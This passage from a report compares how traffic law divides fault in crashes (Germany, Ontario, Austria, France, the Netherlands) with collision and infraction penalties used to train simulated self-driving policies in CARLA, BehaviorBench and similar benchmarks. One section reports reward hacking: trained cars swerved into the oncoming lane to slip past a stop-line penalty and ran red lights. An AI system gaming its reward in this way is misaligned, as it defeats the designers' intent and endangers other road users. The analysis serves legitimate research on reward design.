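German law bases liability first on the danger a car creates by being on the road. Section 7 of the *Road Traffic Act* (2003, juris English version) requires a vehicle's holder, usually its owner, to compensate anyone injured by its operation, even if nobody drove badly. The only general exception is force majeure, an extraordinary outside event. The driver is also liable unless the damage was not his or her fault.

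When two vehicles damage each other, each holder's share of liability under section 17 depends on the circumstances, particularly on which side mainly caused the damage. The Act contains no percentages for these shares. A holder is not liable if the accident was unavoidable, which requires both holder and driver to have taken all due care.

A German driver can bear part of a loss because of a vehicle's "operating risk", without having broken any rule. IWW's *Ein neuer Tummelplatz der Versicherer*, a trade press article, distinguishes this risk from fault and gives the example of driving faster than the advisory 130 km/h on a motorway. But a serious mistake by the other driver can reduce the share for operating risk to zero. Gesetze Bayern's *Zurücktreten der Betriebsgefahr eines Traktorgespanns* (2020) reports such a ruling against the driver of a heavy lorry who met a tractor and trailer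 while doing over 80 km/h in a 60 km/h zone on a narrow, winding road.

GT Sophy's reward had a similar structure, with a small penalty for any contact and larger ones for specific kinds of bad driving.

### One left turn under two systems

Suppose two cars, A and B, approach a junction from opposite directions, both with a green light. A is travelling at 65 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. B turns left across A's path when A is 35 metres away. A's driver takes one second to respond and then brakes at 7 m/s².

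A needs about 41 metres to stop from 65 km/h but has only 35, so it hits the side of B at about 34 km/h. From 50 km/h, A would have needed 28 metres and stopped with 7 metres to spare, so the crash depended on A's speed as well as B's turn.

In Ontario, B is 100% at fault because it turned left into A's path. A's speed doesn't change this unless police charge A's driver with exceeding the limit by at least 16 km/h. If they do, the fixed percentages no longer apply and the insurer must use the ordinary rules of law, which allow fault to be split. At 65 km/h, A is 1 km/h below that threshold.

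In Germany, B also starts at a disadvantage. Courts there presume that a driver who turns left and collides with an oncoming vehicle failed to give way, according to Jura Online's *Anscheinsbeweis bei Verkehrsunfällen*, a teaching sheet on proof in traffic cases. But A can't claim the crash was unavoidable, because keeping to the speed limit would have prevented it. A court would weigh both drivers' mistakes under section 17 and could make both holders pay.

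Austrian courts weigh fault in a similar way, and the shares vary by case. In a 1979 case in JUSLINE, an Austrian legal database, a driver who went too fast in poor visibility bore one third of the fault and the driver who ignored priority bore two thirds. Another set of decisions in JUSLINE includes a case in which a driver who turned left in front of a scooter bore three quarters of the fault, and a related case from 2000 in which a driver who was speeding and reacted late bore two thirds.

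The table compares these outcomes with the simulated rules from earlier sections, assuming A's front hits the middle of B's side. The German row uses the 1979 Austrian split as an illustration.

| Rule | A, speeding | B, turning left |
|---|---|---|
| Ontario's fixed percentages | 0% | 100% |
| Germany, section 17 | perhaps a third | perhaps two thirds |
| Full penalty for every car in a crash | Full | Full |
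| PHASE | Full | Full |
| nuPlan categories (BehaviorBench) | Full | None |
| NAVSIM, full rule | Full | Full |
| NAVSIM, shorter version | Full | None |

Two of the simulated rules depend on which part of each car made contact, so their results are the opposite of Ontario's. The Government of Ontario tells insurers to ignore the point of contact on the insured car, along with the weather, the visibility and the actions of pedestrians.

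Fixed percentages are more predictable than a court's judgement, but they don't remove all disputes. At a junction without signals or signs, Ontario's rules normally put the whole fault on whichever car entered second. If car B entered first and then turned left across car A's path, that rule would put A at fault and another would put B at fault. The rules resolve this conflict by making each driver 50% at fault. Law Times' *Ontario civil* describes an arbitration between two insurers over a collision at an unmarked junction, where a motorcycle hit the side of a car turning left.

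The outcomes of German cases are harder to predict. In a case reported by Gesetze Bayern (2022), one driver was turning left while another overtook. The first court divided the loss equally, and the appeal court changed the split to 15% and 85%.

### The duty to avoid a crash

Right of way doesn't entitle a driver to hit someone. Section 1 of the German traffic code, reproduced in DRK Landesverband Saarland's *Straßenverkehrs-Ordnung (StVO)* (2013), requires constant caution and mutual consideration from everyone on the road. The code also requires drivers to give up priority when the traffic situation makes it necessary.

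This duty can affect who pays. *Vorsicht bei Wendemanöver*, from the German lawyers' association (Deutscher Anwaltverein), describes a driver who made a U-turn on a main road in front of a lorry. The court made the turning driver bear two thirds of the damage and the lorry driver one third, since the lorry driver also had a duty to go slowly enough to stop within the distance he could see. American courts developed a related doctrine, last clear chance, which lets a negligent person recover damages if the other party had the final opportunity to prevent the accident but didn't.

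Penalizing every car in a crash during training gives the car with priority a reason to brake. Penalizing only the car at fault removes that reason, unless fault also depends on whether the car with priority could have avoided the crash. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety includes this condition. The snapshot rules don't, and neither does Ontario's list, which doesn't reduce the turning driver's fault even if the oncoming driver saw the turn and had time to stop.

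Courts can also hold a driver at fault for a crash even if the vehicles didn't touch. Law Times' *Ontario appeal court restores arbitrator's fault ruling* reports on a car that turned left into the path of a motorcycle in 2009, causing an accident without contact. The appeal court put all the fault on the car's driver. A simulator that penalizes only overlapping outlines would not penalize the car. If the motorcycle swerved off the road, the simulator might penalize only the motorcycle.

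Stopping is not an automatic defence either. In a judgment translated by Texas Law, Germany's federal court treated a stationary car on a motorway as part of the danger of operating vehicles, and said a stationary car may be more dangerous than a moving one. In Ontario, the driver of an illegally parked car is 100% at fault if another car hits it outside a city, town or village. In BehaviorBench's version of the nuPlan categories, by contrast, the tested car is never at fault if it was stationary.

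### Presumptions that a driver can rebut

Nobody has a complete record of most crashes, so courts use presumptions to infer fault from a typical pattern unless the accused driver shows that something unusual happened.

Jura Online describes a rear-end crash in which driver B hits K's car after K brakes at a red light. The court presumes that B was inattentive, driving too fast or following too closely. B can rebut this by proving that K had just changed lanes without signalling, and K must then prove that B could still have braked in time.

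PHASE also presumes the car behind is at fault, but its driver cannot rebut this, even if the car in front has just cut in. The designer could add a step that checks whether the car in front changed lanes in the few seconds before the crash, and then whether the car behind had enough room to brake. This step would need only a short record of each car's movements and would run only after a crash.

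Ontario's rear-end rule can't be rebutted in this way, but another rule puts all the fault on a driver who is changing lanes. If both rules apply to the same cut-in, each driver is 50% at fault. Under the nuPlan categories, the crash also counts against both cars if it happens during the lane change.

### Pedestrians and cyclists

Several countries give people outside cars more protection than drivers. France's 1985 traffic accident law, the Badinter law, entitles injured pedestrians, cyclists and passengers to compensation even if they were careless. They lose it only if their own inexcusable fault was the sole cause of the accident. Victims under 16, over 70 or with severe disabilities keep their compensation even then, unless they deliberately sought the injury. A driver's own fault, however, can reduce or rule out their compensation.

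Article 185 of the Dutch Road Traffic Act makes the owner or keeper of a motor vehicle liable when the vehicle injures someone who isn't in a motor vehicle, unless the cause was force majeure. Dutch courts accept this defence only when the driver did nothing wrong and did not have to anticipate what the victim did. Otherwise, a victim aged 14 or over receives at least half of the damages, and a child under 14 normally receives all of them. The main exception is for victims who acted deliberately or almost deliberately.

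Chinese law also treats these crashes differently from crashes between motor vehicles. A driver who was not at fault may still have to pay up to 10% of the part of a pedestrian's loss that compulsory insurance does not cover.

German law gives an injured cyclist the benefit of strict liability and puts the burden of proving carelessness on the other side. In LG München II (2020), a Munich regional court considered a speeding motorcyclist who hit a cyclist from behind as she turned left towards a car park. An expert calculated that the motorcyclist could have avoided her if she was doing 12 km/h and he was at the lower end of the likely speeds, but not if she was doing 15 km/h. The evidence couldn't establish her speed, or whether she had signalled and looked behind her. Because the motorcyclist couldn't prove that she had done anything wrong, the court made him and his insurer pay for all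 her damage. (A higher court issued its own judgment on appeal in 2021.)

A simulator would have recorded both speeds and the cyclist's direction of travel, but whether she looked behind her would depend on how the designer modelled cyclists.

In BehaviorBench, Distelzweig and colleagues go further than any of these laws and count every collision with a pedestrian or cyclist as the tested car's fault, because those road users only replay recorded movements. In simulations where pedestrians also learn, copying the French or Dutch rule could teach them to walk into traffic. A real pedestrian is still injured even if fully compensated, but a simulated one that is exempt from the collision penalty loses nothing unless the designer adds a separate penalty for injury.

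### Violations that harm nobody

A driver who runs a red light at an empty junction owes nobody damages but can still be fined. Traffic law penalizes such driving because it tends to cause accidents, and because other people plan their movements expecting drivers to stop.

The CARLA Leaderboard also penalizes some violations that cause no harm. According to CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0*, version 2.0 multiplied the score by a fixed number for each infraction. Version 2.1 divides the score by one plus the sum of fixed coefficients. People still call these coefficients multipliers, although a higher one now means a heavier penalty. The table shows the effect on a driver that completes its route.

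| Infraction | Multiplier in 2.0 | Coefficient in 2.1 | Score after one (2.1) | Score after four (2.0) | Score after four (2.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 50.0 | 6.3 | 20.0 |
| Hitting another vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 58.8 | 13.0 | 26.3 |
| Hitting a fixed object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 62.5 | 17.9 | 29.4 |
| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 | 24.0 | 38.5 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 71.4 | 24.0 | 38.5 |
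| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 80.0 | 41.0 | 50.0 |

Two further infractions concern delay. A driver that is stuck in a scenario for four minutes incurs a coefficient of 0.40. A driver that moves much more slowly than nearby traffic incurs a coefficient of up to 0.40 each time it completes a quarter of the route.

A first offence has almost the same effect on the score in both versions, but later offences now lower it less. In version 2.1, running a red light lowers a perfect score by 28.6 points. If the driver has already hit a pedestrian, running the light lowers the score by only 8.3. Real licensing systems often work the other way, since a driver who collects enough penalty points loses the licence.

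The coefficients also put different kinds of offence on one scale, so running four stop signs has the same effect on the score as hitting a pedestrian. That may be acceptable for ranking software, but a court would not treat the two as equivalent.

The list has no coefficient for failing to give way to an ordinary car when no red light or stop sign is involved, though this offence matters a great deal in traffic law. If the other car brakes in time, the tested driver receives no penalty.

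### The two approaches side by side

| Feature | Law | Other simulated rules | CARLA Leaderboard 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dividing a crash | Germany weighs the causes; Ontario uses fixed percentages | Usually a full penalty for one car or for both | Full coefficient for the tested car; no fault test listed |
| Right of way | Often decides most of the split | No part of the snapshot rules; a few rewards include it | Only at red lights and stop signs, and for emergency vehicles |
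| Duty to avoid a crash | Yes in Germany; mostly missing from Ontario's list | Yes if every car pays, and under Responsibility-Sensitive Safety | In effect, since collisions count without a fault test |
| Presumption against the car behind | Rebuttable in Germany | Fixed in PHASE | None |
| Stationary car | Can bear part or all of the fault | Never at fault under BehaviorBench's rule | No exception listed |
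| Pedestrians and cyclists | Special protection in France and the Netherlands | Always the tested car's fault in BehaviorBench | Higher coefficient for pedestrians; none listed for cyclists |
| Crash without contact | The driver who caused it can be fully at fault | No collision penalty for that driver | No collision coefficient |
| Violation without harm | Fines and penalty points | Red-light penalty in Tartu; none in the flat scheme | Coefficients of 0.25 to 0.40 |
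| Amount of harm | Damages depend on the actual loss | Fixed, or rises with the car's own speed | Fixed for each type of collision |

### Detection and deterrence

Police and cameras catch only a small fraction of traffic violations. In the usual economic account of deterrence, a driver compares the benefit of an offence with the fine multiplied by the chance of paying it. If the fine for running a red light is €200 and police catch one offender in 200, the expected fine is €1. A simulator that detects every offence and applies a penalty equivalent to €200 would make the expected penalty 200 times as large.

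Scaling all the fines down by the same factor wouldn't solve the problem, because some offences are much easier to catch than others. As an invented example, suppose running a red light and tailgating both carry a €200 fine, but cameras catch one red-light runner in 20 and police catch one tailgater in 2,000. The expected fines are then €10 and €0.10. Equal penalties in a simulator would remove this hundredfold difference. A government may also set a high fine for an offence because it is hard to detect, so the amount can be a poor guide to how dangerous the offence is.

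Besides fines, human drivers risk injury, prosecution, higher insurance premiums and the loss of their licence. Only the reward restrains a simulated car, so a penalty equal to the expected fine would probably be far too weak. A copied fine is too strong in one respect, because the simulator detects every violation, and too weak in another, because the other consequences are missing. There is no reason to expect these errors to cancel out.

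Penalties also differ in timing. A speeding ticket may arrive weeks after the offence, while a simulator can apply the penalty within a tenth of a second. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step and ten steps a second, a penalty delayed by one minute would count for only about 0.2% of its value.

A simulator detects only the violations that someone has defined. The Tartu drivers were penalized every time they touched a stop line on red, but never for failing to give way. A police officer watching the same junction would miss many red-light violations during a shift, but could recognize a driver who forced another to brake.

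Penalizing both violations and crashes can also count the same harm twice. If one failure to give way in 200 causes a crash that does 8 points of harm, the expected harm per failure is 0.04 points. An 8-point penalty for each crash already accounts for that harm on average. A separate penalty for failing to give way may still be useful as a more frequent signal, but the designer should allow for the overlap when setting the amounts.

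### Should training penalties copy the law?

One reason to copy traffic law in simulated penalties is that human drivers expect others to follow it. A car that has learned some other convention will surprise them, even if it never hits a copy of itself. Copying the law also means the designer does not have to invent a standard of good driving, because public authorities have already made many of the difficult choices, such as how much delay to accept in return for safety at a crossing.

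Accountability is another reason. If a car crashes on a real road, a court or insurer will apply local law, and a company can explain its car's behaviour more easily if the training followed the same rules. Germany's Road Traffic Act, in the juris version with amendments up to July 2021, raises the maximum compensation for death or injury from €5 million to €10 million when an automated driving function caused the damage. Vehicles that can't exceed 20 km/h are normally exempt from the holder's strict liability, but not while they are driving autonomously.

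The argument against copying liability rules into a simulator is that they serve purposes that don't exist there. They compensate injured people, and they let courts decide cases without knowing everything that happened. Ontario's rules split fault equally in several situations because nobody can establish who entered a junction first or who ran a stop sign. A simulator records this information. If a designer copied the equal split, the simulator would ignore those records and penalize both cars equally, even when only one had broken a rule.

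Liability shares also don't measure what a driver loses, because insurers usually pay the damages, though the driver's premium may rise later. In Germany, a vehicle's holder can owe compensation even if no one was at fault, so a company that operates automated cars has a financial reason to avoid some crashes that an at-fault penalty would not cover.

These objections are much weaker against rules of conduct. A stop sign has the same purpose in a simulator as on the road, and a training penalty for ignoring it doesn't depend on who would pay for a crash. A simulator could copy these rules and still set crash penalties by their effect on learning, which would keep most of the predictability. Maierhofer and colleagues followed this approach in their formal version of German traffic law, which covers what drivers must do but not how courts divide the damages. The approach would not fully satisfy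 the demand for accountability, since a court may still want to know why a car went ahead when it had priority but could have stopped.

Even rules of conduct vary by place. In the crossing from the start of the report, B is on A's right. If A enters one second before B and they collide, B is 100% at fault in Ontario, where priority to the right applies only if both cars enter at the same time. On an ordinary German street, A should have given way. A Munich court ruled that priority to the right doesn't apply in a German traffic-calmed area, and it split the loss equally between two drivers who were both careless (Gesetze Bayern, 2025). A policy trained on one of these rules would need retraining, or an extra input identifying the local rule, before it could drive lawfully under another.

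## What the trained drivers did instead of what was intended

Adding a traffic rule to the reward doesn't guarantee that the trained cars will obey it. The two Tartu drivers lost points in training for running red lights, yet this was the most common offence in CARLA for the one that travelled farther.

### Red lights

The penalty was meant to make cars wait behind the line. Sisask and colleagues inspected 110 violations, and about 84% of them probably came from the mismatch, described earlier, between the training penalty and CARLA's definition of the offence. Suppose the line is 6 metres before the junction and a car crosses it on yellow at 5 m/s. Once the rear bumper has passed the line, training no longer penalises the car for a red light. The car needs another 1.2 seconds to be fully inside the junction, and CARLA records a violation if the light turns red in that time.

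The other 16%, about 18 violations, were reward hacking, which means avoiding a penalty in a way the designer did not intend. In the training simulator, a stop line covers only the lane that leads into the junction. The car moved into the oncoming lane, passed the end of the line and crossed the junction on red without a penalty. This is more dangerous than driving straight over the line, because the car may also meet traffic head-on. The collision penalty discourages it only when another car is close enough to hit.

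Sisask and colleagues suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, but they haven't trained a driver with it. It could wrongly penalize a car that entered on green and is still in the junction when the light changes. Another option is to move the line to the edge of the junction and apply it to entering cars in every lane. That would close the loophole and make the training penalty similar to CARLA's definition.

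### Stop signs

The stop-sign violations are simpler to explain, because the reward never penalized them. In 62% of them, the driver had nobody to give way to and did what its designers wanted at a give-way line. By the designers' standard, the clear failures are the 14% that were dangerous.

A penalty for not stopping at the line wouldn't necessarily prevent right-of-way violations, because a car can stop and then pull out when another car has the right of way.

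### The Tartu drivers beside Gigaflow

Sisask and colleagues trained a transformer, which relates every object in view to every other, and a simpler network called Deep Sets, with a memory of recent moments. The table compares both networks' CARLA scores with Gigaflow's. The driving score combines route completion with CARLA's infraction multiplier, which is 1 for a drive with no infractions.

| Test routes | Driver | Driving score | Route completed | Infraction multiplier |
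|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaderboard 1.0 | Tartu, Deep Sets | 30 | 56% | 0.60 |
| | Tartu, transformer | 29 | 84% | 0.41 |
| | Gigaflow | 93 | 97% | 0.95 |
| LAV | Tartu, Deep Sets | 27 | 52% | 0.62 |
| | Tartu, transformer | 17 | 80% | 0.34 |
| | Gigaflow | 99 | 99% | 1.00 |
| Longest6 | Tartu, Deep Sets | 18 | 36% | 0.62 |
| | Tartu, transformer | 23 | 67% | 0.44 |
| | Gigaflow | 92 | 99% | 0.93 |

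Infractions explain most of the transformer's low scores. On the Leaderboard routes it would score about 84 without them, so they account for roughly 55 of the 64 points by which it trails Gigaflow. Unfinished routes account for the rest.

The transformer did much better on collisions than on red lights. It hit other vehicles less often than Gigaflow on the Leaderboard routes (a rate of 0.02 against 0.07) and slightly more often on the other two sets. These rates are based on only 15 collisions, but they suggest that the collision penalty carried over to CARLA better than the red-light penalty did.

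Gigaflow's network is about ten times larger, with around 6 million parameters. Sisask and colleagues propose training larger networks for longer, although network size made little difference in their early experiments. Gigaflow also trained on far more driving, 1.6 billion km according to Distelzweig and colleagues. Assuming an average speed of 30 km/h, the transformer drove about 15 million km in its 57 years of training, and the Deep Sets driver drove about 166 million km in its 630 years. The Deep Sets driver completed less of its routes despite training for longer, but the two networks differ too much to show whether the amount of training matters.

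Familiar roads may also have helped Gigaflow, which trained on CARLA's maps. The Tartu drivers sometimes stopped halfway round a tight turn with room to finish it, and Sisask and colleagues suspect that the drivers had never encountered such turns in training. But familiarity with the roads can't explain the whole gap. In Waymax, which recreates recorded American streets that neither system had trained on, the transformer collided in 2.20% of scenes and Gigaflow in 0.43%.

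The red-light violations remain the hardest part to explain. As far as Sisask and colleagues can tell, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights and their penalty in much the same way, but its violation rate on the Leaderboard routes was 0.01, compared with the transformer's 2.20. Perhaps the lines on CARLA's own maps matched the junctions in the test more closely. Training the Tartu network on those maps, with nothing else changed, would show whether that is the reason.

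### Traffic that isn't a copy

Distelzweig and colleagues took a driver trained only among copies of itself and tested it among cars driven by other programs. Its reward covered only reaching the goal, collisions and leaving the road. They ran it in 1,000 scenes chosen for their difficult interactions.

| Surrounding traffic | At-fault collisions | Reached its goal |
|---|---|---|
| Copies of the driver | 0.5% | 96.9% |
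| Learned cars, aggressive | 0.9% | 96.2% |
| Learned cars, normal | 3.4% | 88.8% |
| IDM | 4.0% | 80.2% |
| SMART, which imitates recorded traffic | 4.6% | 81.5% |
| Learned cars, cautious | 5.9% | 76.0% |
| Replayed human traffic | 21.2% | 63.7% |

Some crashes with replayed cars may have been unavoidable, even though the fault rule counts them. A copy might brake or swerve for a car that cuts across its path, while an IDM car keeps going.

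The Tartu driver relied on others in a similar way. Sisask and colleagues examined 56 of their drivers' failures in Waymax. In 11% of them, the driver had moved into another vehicle's lane and that vehicle hit it. In CARLA, the driver sometimes pulled out to pass a vehicle while another was approaching. Both cars braked in time, but then neither made room for the other and the route ended there.

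The BehaviorBench driver did nearly as well among aggressive cars as among copies of itself, and had more than six times as many at-fault collisions among cautious ones. Expecting others to make way therefore can't be the full explanation, because aggressive traffic would then have caused the most trouble. The aggressive cars probably resemble the driver, since their collision coefficient is 0.2 and the driver's is 0.5, compared with 3.0 for the cautious cars. A cautious car may slow down where a copy would have carried on, and a driver that has timed its move to the copy's speed then runs into it.

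More training didn't solve the problem. Distelzweig and colleagues tested versions of the driver saved at different points over 100 billion steps of experience. The collision rate stayed close to zero when the driver shared the road with copies of itself, but in IDM traffic it was about ten times higher and never fell steadily.

A later, more complex reward added terms for comfort and keeping to the lane, and raised the collision coefficient from 0.5 to 3.0. The gap between the two kinds of traffic widened. Since several terms changed at once, this doesn't show that the heavier penalty widened the gap, but it clearly wasn't enough to narrow it.

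### Cars that stop too readily

A car can also avoid collisions by hardly moving, as the merging cars did when their training collapsed into constant braking. It is unclear how strongly this depends on the size of the penalty, because none of these teams raised only the collision penalty and counted how often trained cars stopped. There are measured cases of excess caution, but each has other possible causes.

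Rowe and colleagues tested their camera-based driver, trained by self-play, in HUGSIM, a simulator that reconstructs real streets as realistic camera images. They compared it with the same type of network trained to imitate people. In the hardest scenes, where other vehicles try to cause a crash, the self-play driver scored 21.6 out of 100 and the imitator 32.5. The self-play driver gave way to these vehicles and often got stuck, while the imitator tended to drive fast enough to get away from them.

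Over the whole test, the self-play driver scored slightly higher than the imitator, 38.5 against 35.7. Its average speed when it collided was 1.95 m/s, compared with 5.27 m/s for the imitator. A car at the lower speed has about a seventh of the kinetic energy, so some of the behavior scored as failure is the kind of caution that a collision penalty is meant to produce.

In BehaviorBench, the reward coefficients make a single network drive in an aggressive, normal or cautious style. Among IDM cars, the cautious style reached its goal least often and collided slightly more often than the normal one. Distelzweig and colleagues suggest that hesitating in dense traffic can itself cause a crash. But the normal and cautious styles have the same collision coefficient and differ in the others, including the speed limit for arriving at the goal, which is 20 for the normal style and 5 for the cautious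 one.

Cautious cars can also hold up the cars around them. PDM, a planner that follows written rules and can't change lanes, reached its goal in 35.2% of the interactive scenes when the surrounding cars were aggressive and in 17.2% when they were cautious.

The Tartu driver got stuck in 17% of its CARLA scenarios, with every penalty coefficient at its maximum. Sisask and colleagues don't report rerunning the same routes with a lower collision coefficient to see whether the driver got moving again.

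### Random coefficients, extra terms and a second planner

Based on Gigaflow's results, Distelzweig and colleagues consider random reward coefficients a highly effective way to handle unfamiliar traffic. The drawbacks they mention are Gigaflow's ten days of training and the work of choosing a range for each coefficient.

Random coefficients didn't prevent the Tartu driver's standoffs. The coefficients change how much each car loses in a crash, but the same network still drives every car, so all the cars can share one habit about who makes room. A program that never learned the habit won't follow it, however much the coefficients varied between copies of the network.

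Varying the cars themselves had a more obvious effect. Sisask and colleagues multiplied each steering and acceleration command by a hidden factor between 0.9 and 1.1, which differed from car to car. Without this variation, their drivers steered too much or too little in CARLA and made no meaningful progress.

Extra reward terms seem to improve mainly the behaviour they describe. On a standard measure of how closely simulated traffic resembles recorded traffic, the simple-reward driver scored 0.64 in the interactive scenes, the normal style of the network with the richer reward scored 0.68, and the recordings scored 0.80. The IDM tests showed, though, that terms for comfort and lane-keeping don't train a car to handle unfamiliar drivers.

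Distelzweig and colleagues got better results by keeping the penalty unchanged and adding a second planner, PDM. At each step, PDM tests 15 ways of following the lane at different speeds, assuming that the other cars hold their speed and direction for four seconds. If every option leads to a crash, leaves the road or makes no progress, the learned driver takes over. The software then simulates that driver's eight most likely actions for one second each and picks the best.

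This hybrid reduced at-fault collisions from 4.0% to 0.5% in IDM traffic and from 5.9% to 1.7% among cautious cars. With replayed traffic, the rate was still 14.6%. The hybrid is also more cautious, and in IDM traffic it reached its goal in 66.7% of scenes, compared with 80.2% for the learned driver alone.

### Adding human driving

Recordings of human driving contain information about how people behave that no collision penalty does. Cornelisse and colleagues first trained a network to imitate a small sample of recorded driving. They then trained a second network by self-play, with an added penalty for differences between its action probabilities and the imitator's in the same situation.

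The table shows how the best drivers did on 10,000 unseen scenes. The first two columns of results are for replayed human traffic.

| Human driving used | At-fault collisions | Left the road | Collisions among copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% | 1.0% |
| 10 minutes | 1.4% | 1.4% | 1.0% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% | 0.2% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% | 0.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% | 0.0% |

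Thirty minutes of data was enough for most of the improvement in collisions, although the cars left the road about twice as often as before. The imitator trained on that data drove poorly on its own, reaching its goal without a collision or leaving the road in only 37% of runs. Self-play evidently corrected many of its mistakes while preserving some of its driving style. The combined driver also stayed closer to the human pace, with an average error along the route of 5.6 metres instead of 13.3.

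Varied practice reduced collisions more than human data did. In the 200 most interactive scenes with replayed traffic, a driver that had practised on ten scenes caused a collision in 46.2% of runs without human data and 34.6% with 30 minutes of it. Without human data, practising on 50,000 scenes cut the rate to 4.9%. The better drivers with human data still caused collisions in 2.1% to 2.8% of runs.

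Drivers trained directly against the replayed traffic had a lower at-fault rate in that traffic, between 0.2% and 0.3%. They did worse when they met copies of themselves, at 0.8% to 1.2%. It seems a driver can become too used to human recordings, just as it can to its own copies.

Cornelisse and colleagues say their videos show the drivers trained with human data keeping longer gaps and yielding at junctions, but they don't count how often the correct car gave way. Their drivers also receive no information about traffic lights, so imitation couldn't have taught them to wait at red lights. A fix for Tartu would need recordings that give the network the state of the light.

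*SPACER* (Chang, Rangesh and colleagues, 2025) used a much larger imitator trained on the Waymo recordings. The imitator takes the whole scene as input and assigns a probability to each possible action of each car. The self-play driver receives information only about its own surroundings. During training, it loses points for collisions and is corrected at every step by an amount that depends on how far its choices differ from the imitator's.

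Chang and colleagues point out that this helps with credit assignment, the problem of working out which agent's action, and when, led to a good or bad result. If one car swerves into another, the correction falls mainly on the car that swerved, because few human drivers would have done the same. This partly serves the purpose of a fault rule without needing a crash. But it measures how unusual the driving is, not who is to blame, so a common human fault such as tailgating might bring little correction.

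The correction raised the realism score from 0.710 to 0.741, compared with 0.766 for the imitator. In separate tests of the reward, rewarding cars for actions to which the imitator gave a high probability didn't help, scoring 0.69 against 0.70 for the ordinary reward. Matching the imitator's full range of choices raised the score to 0.73. This made it possible to remove the reward for reaching the goal while keeping the penalties for collisions and leaving the road, which gave 0.74.

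Realism scores are imperfect evidence of good driving because they reward similarity to the recording. In one of Chang and colleagues' examples, the recorded car turned into a parking lot, and the simulated car lost points for continuing along the road, although it drove safely and did not touch the kerb. Where sensor errors make recorded cars appear to collide, simulated traffic scores higher if it repeats the collision.

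### What a better fault rule could change

Changing which drivers are penalised for a crash wouldn't affect the red-light violations, the missed stops at empty junctions or the cars that drove past waiting pedestrians, because none of these involved a crash. Preventing them requires a penalty for the offence itself, or human examples of the correct behaviour.

A fault rule would also do little for some of the crashes. Of the Tartu driver's 15 collisions with vehicles in CARLA, five were side-swipes and three happened while it was passing another vehicle in the oncoming lane. Training already penalized it in full for collisions like these, so a fault rule could at most have left the penalty in place. It might have helped more with the two collisions at four-way stops, where a rule based on priority could have penalized only the car that failed to yield. But copies of a driver that share a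 yielding habit rarely crash at junctions, so even a perfect rule would seldom apply.

A fault rule would matter more if designers added IDM or replayed cars to the training traffic, because these cars sometimes hit a driver that could not have avoided the collision. A snapshot rule wouldn't be enough, since it could clear a driver that moves into an occupied lane and gets hit from the side, which is one of the habits the training would need to correct.

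Better fault rules might also keep some cars from getting stuck. A driver that wasn't penalized when an attacker hit it would have less reason to give way and wait. In HUGSIM's hardest scenes, that could raise both the driver's score and the speed of its collisions.
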